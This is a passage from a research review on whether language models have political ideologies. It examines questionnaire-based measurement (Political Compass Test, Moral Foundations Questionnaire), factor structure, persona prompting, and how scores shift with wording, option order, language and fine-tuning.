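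A third possibility is that a model is a simulator, which plays whichever character the prompt suggests. A base model given the opening of a student union leaflet or a letter to a farming newspaper will continue in the voice of someone who writes such things. On this view, a questionnaire would measure the character, and the model would have no position of its own.

Evidence from persona prompting, in which researchers tell a model to answer as a described person, partly supports this view. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports Political Compass results for 200,000 personas played by several models. The answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B covered about 49 per cent of the chart, compared with 35 per cent for a smaller model of the same family. A single point on the chart therefore describes such a model poorly.

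A language model that can play people with opposing politics may still have a political position of its own. Most of the personas' answers fell in the left-libertarian quadrant, whichever model played them. Debevc and colleagues likewise found that an authoritarian-left persona was the hardest to elicit. These limits could come from a default position that persists when the model plays a role, from the choice of personas, or from how often each kind of person appears in the training text.

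The default may itself be a character, the helpful assistant that post-training produces. Most users talk to this assistant, and "the assistant's answers lean left" is still a meaningful claim even if the same model can play a conservative. Ye and colleagues also describe research on models' internal workings, which found that values learned in training and values requested by a prompt depend on partly different components. So far the finding concerns values in general, but if it also holds for political positions, a model's default would be more than one role among many.

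The choice of respondent also determines what a factor analysis can show.

| Respondents in the analysis | Source of the differences between them | What a factor would describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated runs of one model | Random draws, and earlier answers in the same conversation | Variation around that model's usual answers |
| One model playing many personas | The descriptions that researchers supply | How the model portrays differences between people |
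| Many different models | Training data and post-training | How models differ from one another |

None of these is the same as a sample of voters. A study of personas could exactly reproduce the factors found in humans without showing anything about the model's default position.

### From differences between people to a single respondent

Most of what researchers know about the structure of ideology comes from differences between people. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell conclude that such results describe an individual only under strict conditions that are rarely met. Molenaar, a psychologist, based this argument on theorems about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the statistics across many individuals at one time equal the statistics of one individual over time.

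A relationship found by comparing people can reverse within one person. Fast typists, for example, tend to be more accurate than slow ones, but any one typist who tries to go faster will make more mistakes. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* describes this reversal as a well-known feature of tasks that require quick responses.

Data on emotions and personality also show that patterns across people need not hold within each person. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* summarises a comparison across six samples, in which variation within individuals was up to four times as large as variation between them. People who felt more fear also avoided more, but within some individuals fear and avoidance were unrelated, and in a few the correlation was negative. Similarly, the strong correlation between economic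 and social conservatism among Americans doesn't show that an American who moves right on taxes will also move right on abortion.

Borsboom and colleagues see the same limit in measurement models. They argue that a researcher who wants to draw causal conclusions about one person must explicitly represent the processes within that person. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a latent variable can only be a cause if it acts within the subject. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2017) says this objection makes clear how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are. If Weinberger is right, anyone who says that ideology causes answers must explain how it does so inside a single respondent, whether a voter or a chatbot.

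Borsboom and Haslbeck, in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, argue that a formal theory can connect how one person changes with how people differ, because it can predict both. Once researchers have written down such a theory, they can check both predictions without assuming that the two patterns are the same.

*Statistics is not measurement* bases its version of the argument on the fact that people vary, change and develop. A language model with fixed parameters does not develop between conversations, so if a researcher asks it the same question in a fresh conversation each time, every answer is a draw from the same distribution. This makes a single model easier to describe than a single person, but it also removes the variation that factor analysis needs.

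Under the one-factor equation, two items correlate only to the extent that respondents differ on the construct. Suppose both items have a loading of 0.7 and an error variance of 0.51, so that they correlate at 0.49 among people. If the standard deviation of one model's position across repeated runs is a fifth of the standard deviation among people, and the loadings and error variances stay the same, the correlation falls to about 0.04. If the model's position does not vary at all, the correlation is zero, so a model with a completely definite ideology would show no factor structure over repeated runs.

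If repeated runs of one model don't reproduce the factor structure found in humans, that is weak evidence that the model has no ideology. Sühr and colleagues' own example has this problem. They gave GPT-4 a personality inventory a hundred times and found loadings quite unlike the human ones, but they also had to exclude 18 of the 60 items because the answers never varied.

### Interests and membership

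People's political opinions are usually tied to their interests and the groups they belong to. A farmer who supports farm subsidies gains from them, and a trade unionist may oppose a law because her union does. Philip Converse found that many American voters judged parties by what they did for particular groups and not by any general principle. If these ties are part of ideology, a language model lacks something essential to it, since it has no income and doesn't belong to a class or a church.

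Moral foundations theory traces people's moral concerns to threats such as disease, which a language model does not face. A model can agree that purity matters, but the theory's account of why people agree cannot explain the model's answer.

Some of the usual evidence for validity is unavailable for language models. Psychologists check an ideology scale against voting intention or party membership. Researchers can ask a model how it would vote, but its answer is just another questionnaire response, because the model will never vote.

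Some definitions of ideology do not require the holder to have interests. Many people hold views that go against their own financial interests, and political scientists still describe those views as left-wing or right-wing. Converse's idea of constraint requires only that opinions predict one another, which researchers can test in a model.

Lin proposes an intermediate position in which researchers would study "computational analogs", which keep a construct's role in the theory without assuming that a model and a person work in the same way. In his example, the analog of conscientiousness might be a consistent structure in a model's responses, with no claim about self-discipline. An analog of ideology might be a single tendency that shapes a model's answers about policy, its choice of words and its advice. The label "ideology" would still matter, because readers of a headline about a "left-wing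 chatbot" will probably assume more than the analog implies.

### A questionnaire that the model has already read

The Political Compass Test has been online for about 25 years, and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire has been published in research articles with its scoring key. Language models' training data probably include both, along with many descriptions of how liberals and conservatives answer. A model could therefore reproduce a familiar pattern of answers without having anything like a political outlook. There is direct evidence that some models recognise questionnaire items.

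Lin describes how well-known inventories could mislead a researcher. Models may show high internal consistency and stable factors on them, but both can disappear when the wording departs from what the models saw in training. Good results on the usual statistics would then be least informative for the inventories that models know best.

Contamination of the training data is a weaker objection to political scores than to exam results. An exam question has one correct answer to memorise, but the web contains people who agree with any given political proposition and people who don't, so having read the proposition doesn't explain why a model would take one side. Contamination is therefore a more serious problem for evidence about structure, which a model could learn from descriptions of the scale, than for evidence about which way its answers lean.

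A researcher can check whether a model recognizes a questionnaire by writing new items on the same issues. If the model's lean disappears, the model was probably responding to the old questionnaire. But Ye and colleagues warn that rewritten items may cover the construct poorly or introduce something irrelevant, and that researchers rarely check for this. A changed score could then mean that the new items measure something else.

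### Manifestos, parties and newspapers

Political scientists have long given left-right positions to things without minds. Coders for the Manifesto Project, which studies party politics, divide election programmes into short statements and sort them into categories. The project's standard left-right score is the percentage of statements in right-wing categories minus the percentage in left-wing ones. A programme with 30 per cent right-wing and 18 per cent left-wing statements scores +12.

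A newspaper can have a measurable political slant that is useful to know about even if no single person's outlook produced it. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro identified phrases that Republicans or Democrats in Congress used more often, such as "death tax" for the estate tax, and counted them in American newspapers. A newspaper's slant followed its readers' politics much more closely than its owner's.

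These scores work because they summarise text and do not claim to detect a hidden cause. In the one-factor model, the construct produces the answers. Psychometricians call this a reflective model. In a formative model, the score is built from the answers, usually as a weighted sum:

η = τ + γ₁y₁ + γ₂y₂ + … + δ

Here η is the score, each y is an answer or a count, each γ is its weight, τ is a constant and δ is whatever the answers leave out. The coordinates of the Political Compass Test are formative in this sense, since the website adds up weighted answers. Borsboom (2006) points out that the results of principal component analysis, a common method for reducing many items to a few dimensions, are also formative. Such a component is "caused" by the items, as a total is, so it cannot explain why anyone gave those answers. Sühr and colleagues used this method to estimate the loadings in their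 GPT-4 example, so the example compares two summaries of answers and does not test whether one trait caused the answers.

A language model can have a left-right score as legitimately as a manifesto can, provided that the score only summarises text. Choosing which text to summarise is harder for a model, because it can produce unlimited text whose content depends on the prompt, whereas a manifesto is a fixed document that a party has adopted and a newspaper publishes a limited number of articles. The comparison with manifestos and newspapers also supports scoring what a model writes in ordinary use much more strongly than scoring the options it ticks on a questionnaire.

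Several voting advice websites ask political parties to respond to the same statements as voters. When a party ticks "agree", its officials have decided on that answer, and voters can hold the party to it. A model's answer is not a commitment of this kind, so a researcher has to show by other means that the answer is connected to what the model does elsewhere.

### Ideology as a stable pattern of responses

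Some philosophers hold that believing something means tending to act and speak in certain ways. On this view, believing that taxes are too high means tending to say so when asked, favour candidates who would cut them, and complain about the tax bill. If ideology is a disposition of this kind, whether a model really has one is only a question of how it responds.

Ye and colleagues similarly define a construct in a language model as a "synthetic behavioral manifestation", meaning a systematic pattern of responses, without claiming that a psychological state underlies it. This definition suits practical questions, such as whether a company's chatbot summarises the news with a political slant. Such a slant matters to the company's readers whether or not the chatbot believes anything.

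Stable answers are not enough to show that a language model has an ideology. A program that looked up each Political Compass proposition in a table of stored answers would be perfectly stable, but it would have no response to a proposition that isn't in the table. An ideology has to extend to new questions and stay consistent when the wording is reversed, as from "taxes are too high" to "taxes are too low".

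The disagreement is over how widely a model's tendency must extend to count as an ideology. A model might reliably choose left-wing options on questionnaires but show no left-wing tendency when it writes essays. Its questionnaire tendency would still be a construct by Ye and colleagues' definition, but most readers would not call it an ideology. A researcher who reports it should say that it concerns questionnaires only.

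### The case for standard inventories

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, argue that human inventories are a sensible place to start. Training text contains traces of its writers' values and beliefs, and models pick these up whether or not their developers intend it. Pellert and colleagues call the results psychological traits, "metaphorically speaking". Established inventories measure each trait with several items, apply a published scoring rule, and are based on a theory of the trait. Questions researchers invent for one study usually have none of these advantages.

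One study tested older models related to BERT, a type of language model used mostly to classify text. For each item, the model estimated how strongly the statement implied each answer option, and the score was calculated from the resulting probabilities. This avoided random sampling, and the study excluded ChatGPT and its relatives partly for that reason. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the models generally put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity than politically moderate Americans did. Results on a separate scale of beliefs about gender leaned the same way, with all the models tending to reject statements such as "Nonbinary gender identities are valid".

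Agreement between two instruments is a small piece of convergent evidence. The apparent conservatism contrasts with the left-libertarian scores in the persona studies. Both results could be correct, because the studies used differently trained models and elicited answers in different ways. But neither score shows how a model behaves. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that several of their assumptions are untested and that nobody has established how such traits affect a model's other work.

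Their case therefore depends on later validation, and Ye and colleagues' review is not very encouraging. It reports that the human structure of personality and values often fails to appear in models, and that models tend to be more reliable on personality tests than on political opinion surveys. It also finds that models lack norms. A student's score can be at the 90th percentile of university students, but nobody has defined a comparable reference group for models.

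Another possible explanation for the failures of structure is the self-report format. Lin cites work in which values followed the expected human pattern much more closely when researchers inferred them from a model's free text instead of its ratings. If the construct applies to models but the self-report format does not work for them, that would support applying human theories to models, but not giving them the human questionnaires.

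### More evidence for stronger claims

Lin proposes that the evidence a study needs should depend on what it claims. He calls this a dual-validity framework because it combines psychometrics with research on causal inference. Researchers use the first to work out what a score means and the second to judge whether a study's design supports its conclusion, for instance whether the researcher's change produced the effect and whether the result would recur with other models.

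Using a language model as a tool, such as to classify speeches as left-wing or right-wing, requires the least evidence. The researcher mainly needs to show that the classifications are accurate and reliable. Saying that the model itself leans left also requires evidence that its scores measure ideology. Saying that it can stand in for Democratic voters further requires evidence that its answers match those of real Democrats even when the wording changes. The most demanding claim, that the model reveals how ideology works in the human mind, requires evidence that its internal processes resemble ours.

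The causal half of the framework exposes problems that a factor analysis would miss. Lin describes an experiment in which researchers raised the price of a product from $5 to $8 to see whether a model playing a customer would still buy it. The model apparently inferred that the whole market had changed, including competitors' prices, and at first it became more willing to buy as the price rose. Political personas carry the same risk. A prompt that changes only a voter's occupation to "farmer" may lead the model to assume an age, a region and a religion as well, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the whole shift in ideology to the occupation.

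### What each position predicts

Most of these arguments lead to different expectations about what researchers will find, which makes them easier to settle than arguments about definitions alone.

| Position | Stability | Structure | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human calibration does not carry over | No firm prediction | Loadings and intercepts differ from people's | Scores are a poor guide to other tasks |
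| The model plays characters | Hints about the speaker shift the score | Factors appear when personas vary | Follows the character in the current prompt |
| The model recognises the questionnaire | High for familiar items, lower for new ones | Human-like on well-known scales only | Largely unrelated to the score |
| Ideology is a stable pattern of responses | High across wordings and formats | Related opinions fit together, though not necessarily as in people | The same lean in essays, summaries and advice |
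| Standard inventories transfer | High | The same factors as in people | Scores predict behaviour much as they do in people |

The two sides would still interpret some results differently, because they assume different accounts of validity. Sühr and colleagues adopt the causal definition, which requires that the attribute exist and cause the scores. Pellert and colleagues rely more on whether the scores relate to other measures as expected, so correlations with other tests and with behaviour would largely satisfy them. Someone who treats the score as a summary, like a manifesto score, doesn't need a hidden cause or a factor structure, but does need the summary to hold for the text people care about.

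The causal account is easier to test in models than in people. As Sühr and colleagues point out, researchers can change a model's training, parameters or context and observe the effect. For example, they could train a copy of a model on conservative essays about subjects the scale doesn't mention. If its scale scores and news summaries both moved to the right, that would be better evidence of a common cause than any correlation between answers. If only the scores moved, the scale would be measuring something narrower than ideology.

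Any test against behaviour also depends on how stable the questionnaire score is. Lin notes that a score's observed correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. With a reliability of 0.40, the highest possible correlation is about 0.63, even if the researcher measures the behaviour perfectly. A weak link between a model's questionnaire score and its essays could therefore mean that the model has no general political lean, or only that the score is too unstable to reveal one.

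## Scores under changed wording, answer format and language

A questionnaire score can predict what a model does elsewhere only if the score is reasonably stable. Researchers have tested stability by changing things that should make no political difference, such as the phrasing of the request, the order of the answer options or the language, and measuring how much the score changes. Most used the Political Compass Test (PCT), so their results apply directly to ideology. The main exception is Jung and colleagues, who tested the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and two prejudice scales.

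### Ticked options and written answers

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave the PCT to models such as GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, first requiring them to pick one of the four options and then letting them answer in their own words. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues summarise the study in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), saying that answers flipped when the models had to choose an option and changed again under minimal paraphrases. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, the written answers expressed clearer positions that were more libertarian and further right, while the multiple-choice format often produced neutral replies or refusals.

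The PCT is prone to such flips because it has no midpoint. A model that would normally write two balanced paragraphs about a proposition has to agree or disagree. It might assign 51 per cent probability to the agreeing options and 49 per cent to the disagreeing ones, in which case a trivial change of wording could reverse its answer. The score would change without the model having reversed a firm position.

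### Sampling settings, prompts and fine-tuning

Kamal and colleagues studied which parts of the procedure change the score. The "factor analysis" in their title refers to experimental factors, the things a researcher varies, not to latent factors that explain correlations between items. Their main method was analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether average scores differ between conditions by more than expected from the variation within each condition.

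They tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using ten prompts from Röttger and colleagues. Only the wording of the request changed between prompts, for example from "Choose one of the following options" to "State your opinion on the following proposition". They ran each prompt with every combination of two temperatures, two values of top-k (which restricts the draw to the k most likely tokens) and two numbers of beams (candidate answers developed in parallel before one is chosen), for a total of 80 tests per model.

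Temperature and top-k made no detectable difference to any model's coordinates. The number of beams affected Falcon's coordinates on both axes and, judging by the paper's detailed results, Llama's on the social axis. The temperature result is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because the software may have ignored the setting. On the 8values quiz, Falcon and Mistral got the same average scores at both temperatures, apart from rounding error, which would happen if the software always chose the most likely answer.

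The prompts had a clearer effect. They significantly shifted the economic coordinate of all four models, but the social coordinate of only one, Gemma. On 8values, they affected most of the axes.

Kamal and colleagues then fine-tuned the models (trained them a little further on new text). For each of four tasks, they paired a politically neutral dataset with a political one.

| Task | Neutral data | Political data |
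| --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | Film reviews | News articles labelled by political leaning |
| Conversation | General conversations | American voters' conversations with chatbots about politics |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political question-and-answer sessions |
| Summarising | Scientific papers | News about politics |

With four models, four tasks and two axes, there are 32 comparisons with the original models for each type of training data. The score shifted significantly in 26 of them after neutral training and in 24 after political training. Some shifts from neutral data were large. For example, training on summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's economic coordinate by 4.3 points.

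On the causal account of validity, variation in the attribute should cause variation in the score. Scientific papers and mathematics problems contain almost no politics, so if training on them changes a model's score, something other than political content is causing the change. Kamal and colleagues add that mathematical formulae would not change a person's politics.

Another explanation is less damaging to the test. Fine-tuning alters the whole model, so it may have weakened habits that post-training instilled, including political ones. The test would then have correctly measured a change in the model, even though the new training text had nothing to do with politics. Kamal and colleagues did not check whether the model's essays or advice moved in the same direction as its score, which would be necessary to distinguish the two explanations.

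Neutral and political training data shifted the score about equally often, but the neutrally and politically trained versions of a model differed significantly from each other on the social axis in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. After training on conversations, the two versions of Llama scored 2.25 points apart, on opposite sides of the original model. Political content therefore affects the score, but so does unrelated content, which is the problem for validity.

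The significance tests are also lenient, because they treat each model's 80 tests as independent. If temperature and top-k change nothing, those 80 are largely the same few tests repeated, and small differences look more certain than they are.

### Why model identity can explain 90 per cent of the variance

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, used ten prompts from the same source and concluded that phrasing hardly matters. They gave the PCT, 8values and SapplyValues to seven models under each prompt. A two-way ANOVA then divided the variation in scores into a part that depends on the model, a part that depends on the prompt, and a remainder. The share that belongs to each part is called eta squared:

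η² = sum of squares for the effect / total sum of squares

| Axis | Model | Prompt | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8values, economic | 98.1% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| PCT, economic | 96.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| PCT, social | 94.8% | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| SapplyValues, economic | 94.5% | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| SapplyValues, progressive-conservative | 90.1% | 1.7% | 8.2% |

These shares depend on which models the researchers chose. Suppose the average scores of a set of models have a standard deviation of 3 points, while prompts and random noise each add a standard deviation of 0.5. The variances are 9, 0.25 and 0.25, so model identity explains 95 per cent of the total. If the models' averages had a standard deviation of only 0.5, model identity would explain just a third of the variance, even though the prompts would move the scores as much as before.

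The shares also depend on how mild the variants are. Sakhawat and colleagues deliberately left the statements unchanged, arguing that a reworded scale would need new validation. That rule is sensible for human testing, but it limits their finding to changes in the sentence that introduces each statement, which are about the mildest a researcher can make.

The prompt's share also leaves out interactions between prompt and model. If a prompt moves one model two points left and another two points right, its average effect is zero and its influence is counted in the remainder. The remainder in this set is small enough that model identity would still have the largest share even if the whole remainder came from interactions, but this may not hold for other models or stronger prompt variants.

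The two studies are therefore compatible. Kamal and colleagues asked whether prompts detectably move a given model's score, and Sakhawat and colleagues asked how large the movement is compared with the differences between models. The second result gives some support for using the scores to rank very different models, but not for using them to tell whether one model's economic score is −2 or −3.

### Sources of variation within one model

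In September 2026, Debevc and colleagues published a decomposition of the variance within individual models. They tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and varied much more than the opening sentence. They used 14 languages, five phrasings of the instruction, several notes about the purpose of the test, four formats for the answer keys and four arrangements of the options. Testing every combination was impractical, so they drew 300 for each condition with Latin hypercube sampling, which makes each value of each factor appear about equally often.

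They did not sample answers but read the model's probabilities for the four options, which allowed them to split the variance of a coordinate C in two:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

Here s is one combination of prompt settings, such as language and phrasing. The first term is the average spread of the model's answer probabilities when the prompt is fixed. The second is how much the expected coordinate varies between prompts.

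When Debevc and colleagues lowered the temperature in the larger models, answers to the same prompt varied less but answers to different wordings varied more, so total uncertainty stayed roughly constant. Much of the uncertainty that a temperature of zero hides will therefore reappear when someone rewords the prompt.

Language, instruction phrasing, option order and the notes about the test significantly shifted both coordinates of all seven models above 1 billion parameters. With so many combinations, almost any real effect is significant, so the effect sizes matter more. Most of the notes had modest effects, and telling a model that it was taking a political test moved most runs slightly towards the centre. One note, an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", had a much larger effect. When models wrote out their answers before choosing an option,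 it raised the social coordinate by 0.6 to 3.1 points, towards the authoritarian end. With no persona assigned, it also raised agreement with a proposition about racial superiority by 1.3 steps on the four-point scale.

The order of the options can produce an apparent ideology by itself. A model that always picks the first option in the standard order scores 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis and zero on the economic axis. This is because agreement and disagreement balance out across the economic propositions, whereas agreement counts in one direction on 31 social propositions and in the other on 12. The 19 uncancelled propositions are worth about 0.23 points each, which accounts for nearly all of the distance. Debevc and colleagues removed the effect by averaging over four arrangements of labels and answer keys. If a study always presents the options in the same order, its results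 can't show how much of a social score comes from that order.

Their results also show that a stable score can be misleading. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, hardly responded to several of the changes that moved the others. Its score stayed close to zero because its answers had no consistent connection to the content of the propositions. Exactly half of its preferred answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, as would be expected by chance. In the largest Gemma model, the share was about 70 per cent on both axes, so its lean was real but far from uniform across propositions.

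Debevc and colleagues repeated the comparison of ticked and written answers in English. The model first wrote a reply and then chose the option that matched it. When both were unambiguous, they agreed 95 per cent of the time. Compared with direct multiple choice, this procedure moved scores 0.65 points left and 0.72 points towards libertarian, although both intervals included zero. When Qwen models also wrote out their reasoning beforehand, the differences grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points. Only 12 prompt combinations per model matched exactly, so these figures are rough. Gurgurov and colleagues report a rightward shift for Röttger's older models, which suggests that written answers do not consistently move scores in one political direction.

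### Reworded items and reversed options

Jung and colleagues reworded every item of the MFQ and the two prejudice scales while trying to preserve its meaning, and counted how many of a model's answers stayed the same. They also reversed the answer options, so that the list ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and changed the end of the prompt from "Your answer:" to "Your answer?".

Even a careful rewording can change the meaning slightly, so people might not answer both versions identically either. Jung and colleagues therefore gave the original and reworded items to 150 Americans. On all three scales, most models were about as consistent as these people. The exceptions were on the racism scale. Two small Gemma models fell below the normal human range in all five runs, Llama 3.1 8B in three, and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychological experiments, in one.

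This is also limited evidence that models are not just recognising a published questionnaire. The new items were not in their training data, but models may still recognise a close paraphrase.

Reversing the options reduced consistency much more, with considerable drops on all three tests, including the MFQ. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were especially inconsistent. Earlier research that Jung and colleagues cite found little or no such effect in people. In their March 2026 version, which covers 17 models instead of 13, Jung and colleagues describe reliability across all the variations as moderate.

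If a model favours the last option in the list, all five moral foundations look important when the options run from least to most important, and unimportant when the order is reversed. Subtracting the individualizing score from the binding score removes most of this effect, just as it corrects for people who rate everything high, unless the bias is stronger for some items than for others. Running the questionnaire in both orders would show whether a given model's bias varies between items.

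The consistency measure also counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as a change, equal to a move from "agree" to "disagree", so a model can have low consistency without switching sides.

### The same test in English, Spanish and French

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the PCT. They sent each proposition in a separate request and ran the whole test four times at a temperature of 0.5. In the table, lower numbers are further left on the economic axis and more libertarian on the social axis.

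| Model | Economic: English | Spanish | French | Social: English | Spanish | French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 | −3.87 | −3.23 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 | −5.28 | −6.74 | −7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 | −6.09 | −6.67 | −6.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 | −6.03 | −6.44 | −6.65 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 | −5.35 | −6.55 | −7.39 |

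Fourteen of the 15 positions are in the left-libertarian quadrant, so the broad label holds in all three languages, but the order of the models changes. The five models form ten pairs. Between English and Spanish, four pairs reverse their order on each axis. Between English and French, four reverse on the economic axis and five on the social axis. A completely random second ranking would reverse five of the ten pairs on average, so the English ranking of these models is almost useless for predicting their ranking in the other two languages.

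Levy Yeyati and colleagues warn that some of these models are nearly tied. In English, for example, the three GPT models are within 0.07 points of each other on the economic axis, so random variation between runs could easily change their order. Yet their order on that axis is the same in every language. Nine of the 17 total reversals involve models at least half a point apart in both languages. All four economic reversals in Spanish involve Mistral Large, which moves from the furthest right of the five models to the furthest left.

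In an analysis of variance of the economic coordinates in this table, model identity accounts for 54 per cent of the variance and language for only 0.4 per cent. Most of the other 45 per cent or so is interaction between model and language, because language affects the models differently. French moves GPT-3.5 almost five points to the right and GPT-5.2 almost two points to the left, so the average hardly changes. Without GPT-3.5, the share of model identity falls from 54 to 7 per cent, so including or omitting this one old model would greatly change a study's conclusion about stability.

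### Is it the language or the translation?

Official translations may differ from the English original in meaning, and a model might respond to that difference. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore used DeepL, a machine translation service, to produce new Spanish and French versions. The new Spanish text differed from the official one on 55 of the 62 propositions.

They recalculated each shift 10,000 times with random selections of propositions to find out whether it depended on only a few of them. Thirteen of the original shifts passed this check. With the new translations, 12 of those 13 kept their direction and passed again, and 13 of the 17 reversals in the rankings appeared in both versions. Peculiarities of the official translations therefore can't explain most of the differences.

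They also reworded all three versions by translating them into German and back. Here the results were less stable. GPT-3.5 had moved 2.1 points to the right in Spanish with the official wording, but this shift disappeared with the reworded test. Spanish moved four of the five models to the left on the reworded test, whereas with the official wording it had clearly done so only for Mistral Large.

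When the propositions were reworded in English, the economic coordinates of four models also moved between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right, as far as many changes of language had moved them. Levy Yeyati and colleagues collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so they do not attribute the whole difference to wording. Yet the answers to individual propositions in the two English versions correlated at 0.92 across all models. A shift that is equal across all items does not affect a correlation, so small movements in the same direction can add up to a noticeable change in the coordinate while the correlation stays high. Studies that report only correlations between item versions can miss such a change.

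On another questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, language still changed the scores, but for different models and sometimes in different directions. A finding such as "Spanish makes this model more left-wing" is therefore not stable across questionnaires.

### Other evidence on language

In *Navigating the Political Compass* (2025), Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin also found that language had a large effect on scores. They gave the PCT to 15 models in 33 languages, and also told the models to answer as people of different nationalities. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, changing the language scattered a model's positions about two and a half times as far as changing the nationality did. Because every version was a machine translation, the design cannot separate the effect of a language from the effect of its translation.

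Gurgurov and colleagues avoided that problem by using official translations in 14 languages, and they phrased the request 11 ways in each. For Aya-Expanse-32B, social scores differed significantly in 53 of the 91 language pairs and economic scores in 44. For Qwen-3-8B, the numbers were 16 and 13. Larger models generally had significant differences in more pairs, but the differences were not necessarily larger. On the chart, Aya-Expanse-32B's languages formed a much tighter cluster than those of the smaller Aya-Expanse model. Smaller differences between languages become significant when a model's answers vary less from one phrasing to another.

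Some differences between languages may also come from missing answers. Llama-3.1-8B failed to give a usable answer nearly sixty times as often in Russian as in English. Its Russian coordinates are therefore based on fewer propositions, which may not be representative of the full set.

Two of the studies found fairly similar typical shifts between languages. Debevc and colleagues report shifts of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues report average shifts between English and Spanish of 0.80 on the economic axis and 0.86 on the social axis. A shift of this size rarely moves a strongly left-libertarian score to another quadrant, but it can change the order of models that score similarly.

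Weeber, Ceron and Padó came to the opposite conclusion in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2026). They used 239 statements from voting advice websites in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. As Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe it, differences between languages were negligible overall and significant on only a few issues. For example, support for environmental protection was stronger in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. When the researchers trained models towards a political position using only English data, answers shifted almost equally in all five languages.

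Both studies included English, Spanish and French, so the choice of languages does not explain the disagreement. One likely reason is that Weeber and colleagues kept only the six of 15 models that passed a robustness screening. Models that give steady answers to reworded questions in one language may also be steadier across languages, so the screening could have removed much of the instability. The questions also differ, since voting advice statements usually concern specific policies, while many PCT propositions are general maxims whose political meaning depends more on phrasing. If either explanation is right, researchers could reduce the effect of language by selecting models and items more carefully, but results from screened models would be weak evidence about the models that failed the screening.

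### Unstable answers from people

Kamal and colleagues did not test any people. They assume that people give the same answers whether a survey says "state your opinion" or "answer this question", which is plausible for such a slight change. But people's answers are far from perfectly stable, as Bruinsma found with reworded statements. Philip Converse analysed interviews with the same Americans over four years and found that many people's answers on policy issues changed almost as if at random. He concluded that these people had no real opinion on those issues.

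Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions could produce unstable answers even from people whose opinions were settled. Likewise, if a model's score changes with the wording, the model may have no political lean, or it may have one that the questionnaire measures badly. The first explanation fits Gemma 3 1B well, but it is hard to reconcile with most of the larger models in these studies, which score consistently as left-libertarian across prompts and languages.

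Survey researchers can tolerate much random error in individuals' answers because it largely averages out over many items and respondents. Averaging over prompts does the same for a model's random error, and Debevc and colleagues tried to do this with 300 combinations. But the average describes the mix of prompts and languages that the researchers chose. A French speaker using GPT-3.5 would have got answers near the economic centre, whatever the model's average over three languages.

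Comparisons between models are also more fragile than comparisons between people. If a leading question pushed all voters equally far to the right, a researcher could still tell which voters were more right-wing. Switching the test to Spanish, however, moved GPT-3.5 2.1 points to the right and Mistral Large 1.7 points to the left. Giving every model the same version of the test therefore does not ensure that a comparison made in one language holds in another.

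## Factor structure when different models are the respondents

Factor analysis needs varied respondents, which researchers can get by giving a questionnaire to many language models and counting each model as one respondent. The factors then describe how models differ. If the economic items of a left-right scale correlate across models, a model that picks the left-wing option on taxes will probably also pick it on welfare, and "economically left-wing" describes a real difference between models.

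### Few models, with common ancestors

Suppose a researcher gives the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test (PCT) to 26 models. She then has to estimate 1,891 pairwise correlations between propositions from only 26 sets of answers. Once she subtracts the average answer to each proposition, the 26th model's values follow from those of the other 25, so the correlation matrix has rank at most 25. At least 37 of its 62 principal components therefore explain none of the variance.

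Confirmatory factor analysis usually can't run when there are fewer models than items, because its standard fitting method requires a covariance matrix that can be inverted. Principal component analysis still runs, but it will find a sizeable first component even in noise. By a standard approximation, if all 26 models answered at random, the first component would explain about 11 per cent of the variance, compared with the 1.6 per cent that a single item contributes.

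The individual correlations are also imprecise. A correlation of 0.3 across 26 models has a 95 per cent interval from −0.10 to 0.62. The same correlation among the 1,282 Norwegians who answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) would have an interval from 0.25 to 0.35.

Even these figures are too optimistic, because they hold only if the models are independent. Companies train on much of the same web text, and they often build several products from one base model. Suppose the 26 models come from two companies, and one company's post-training shifts answers to the left on economic items and in a libertarian direction on social ones. The two sets of items will correlate strongly across the models, but the correlation will effectively rest on two observations.

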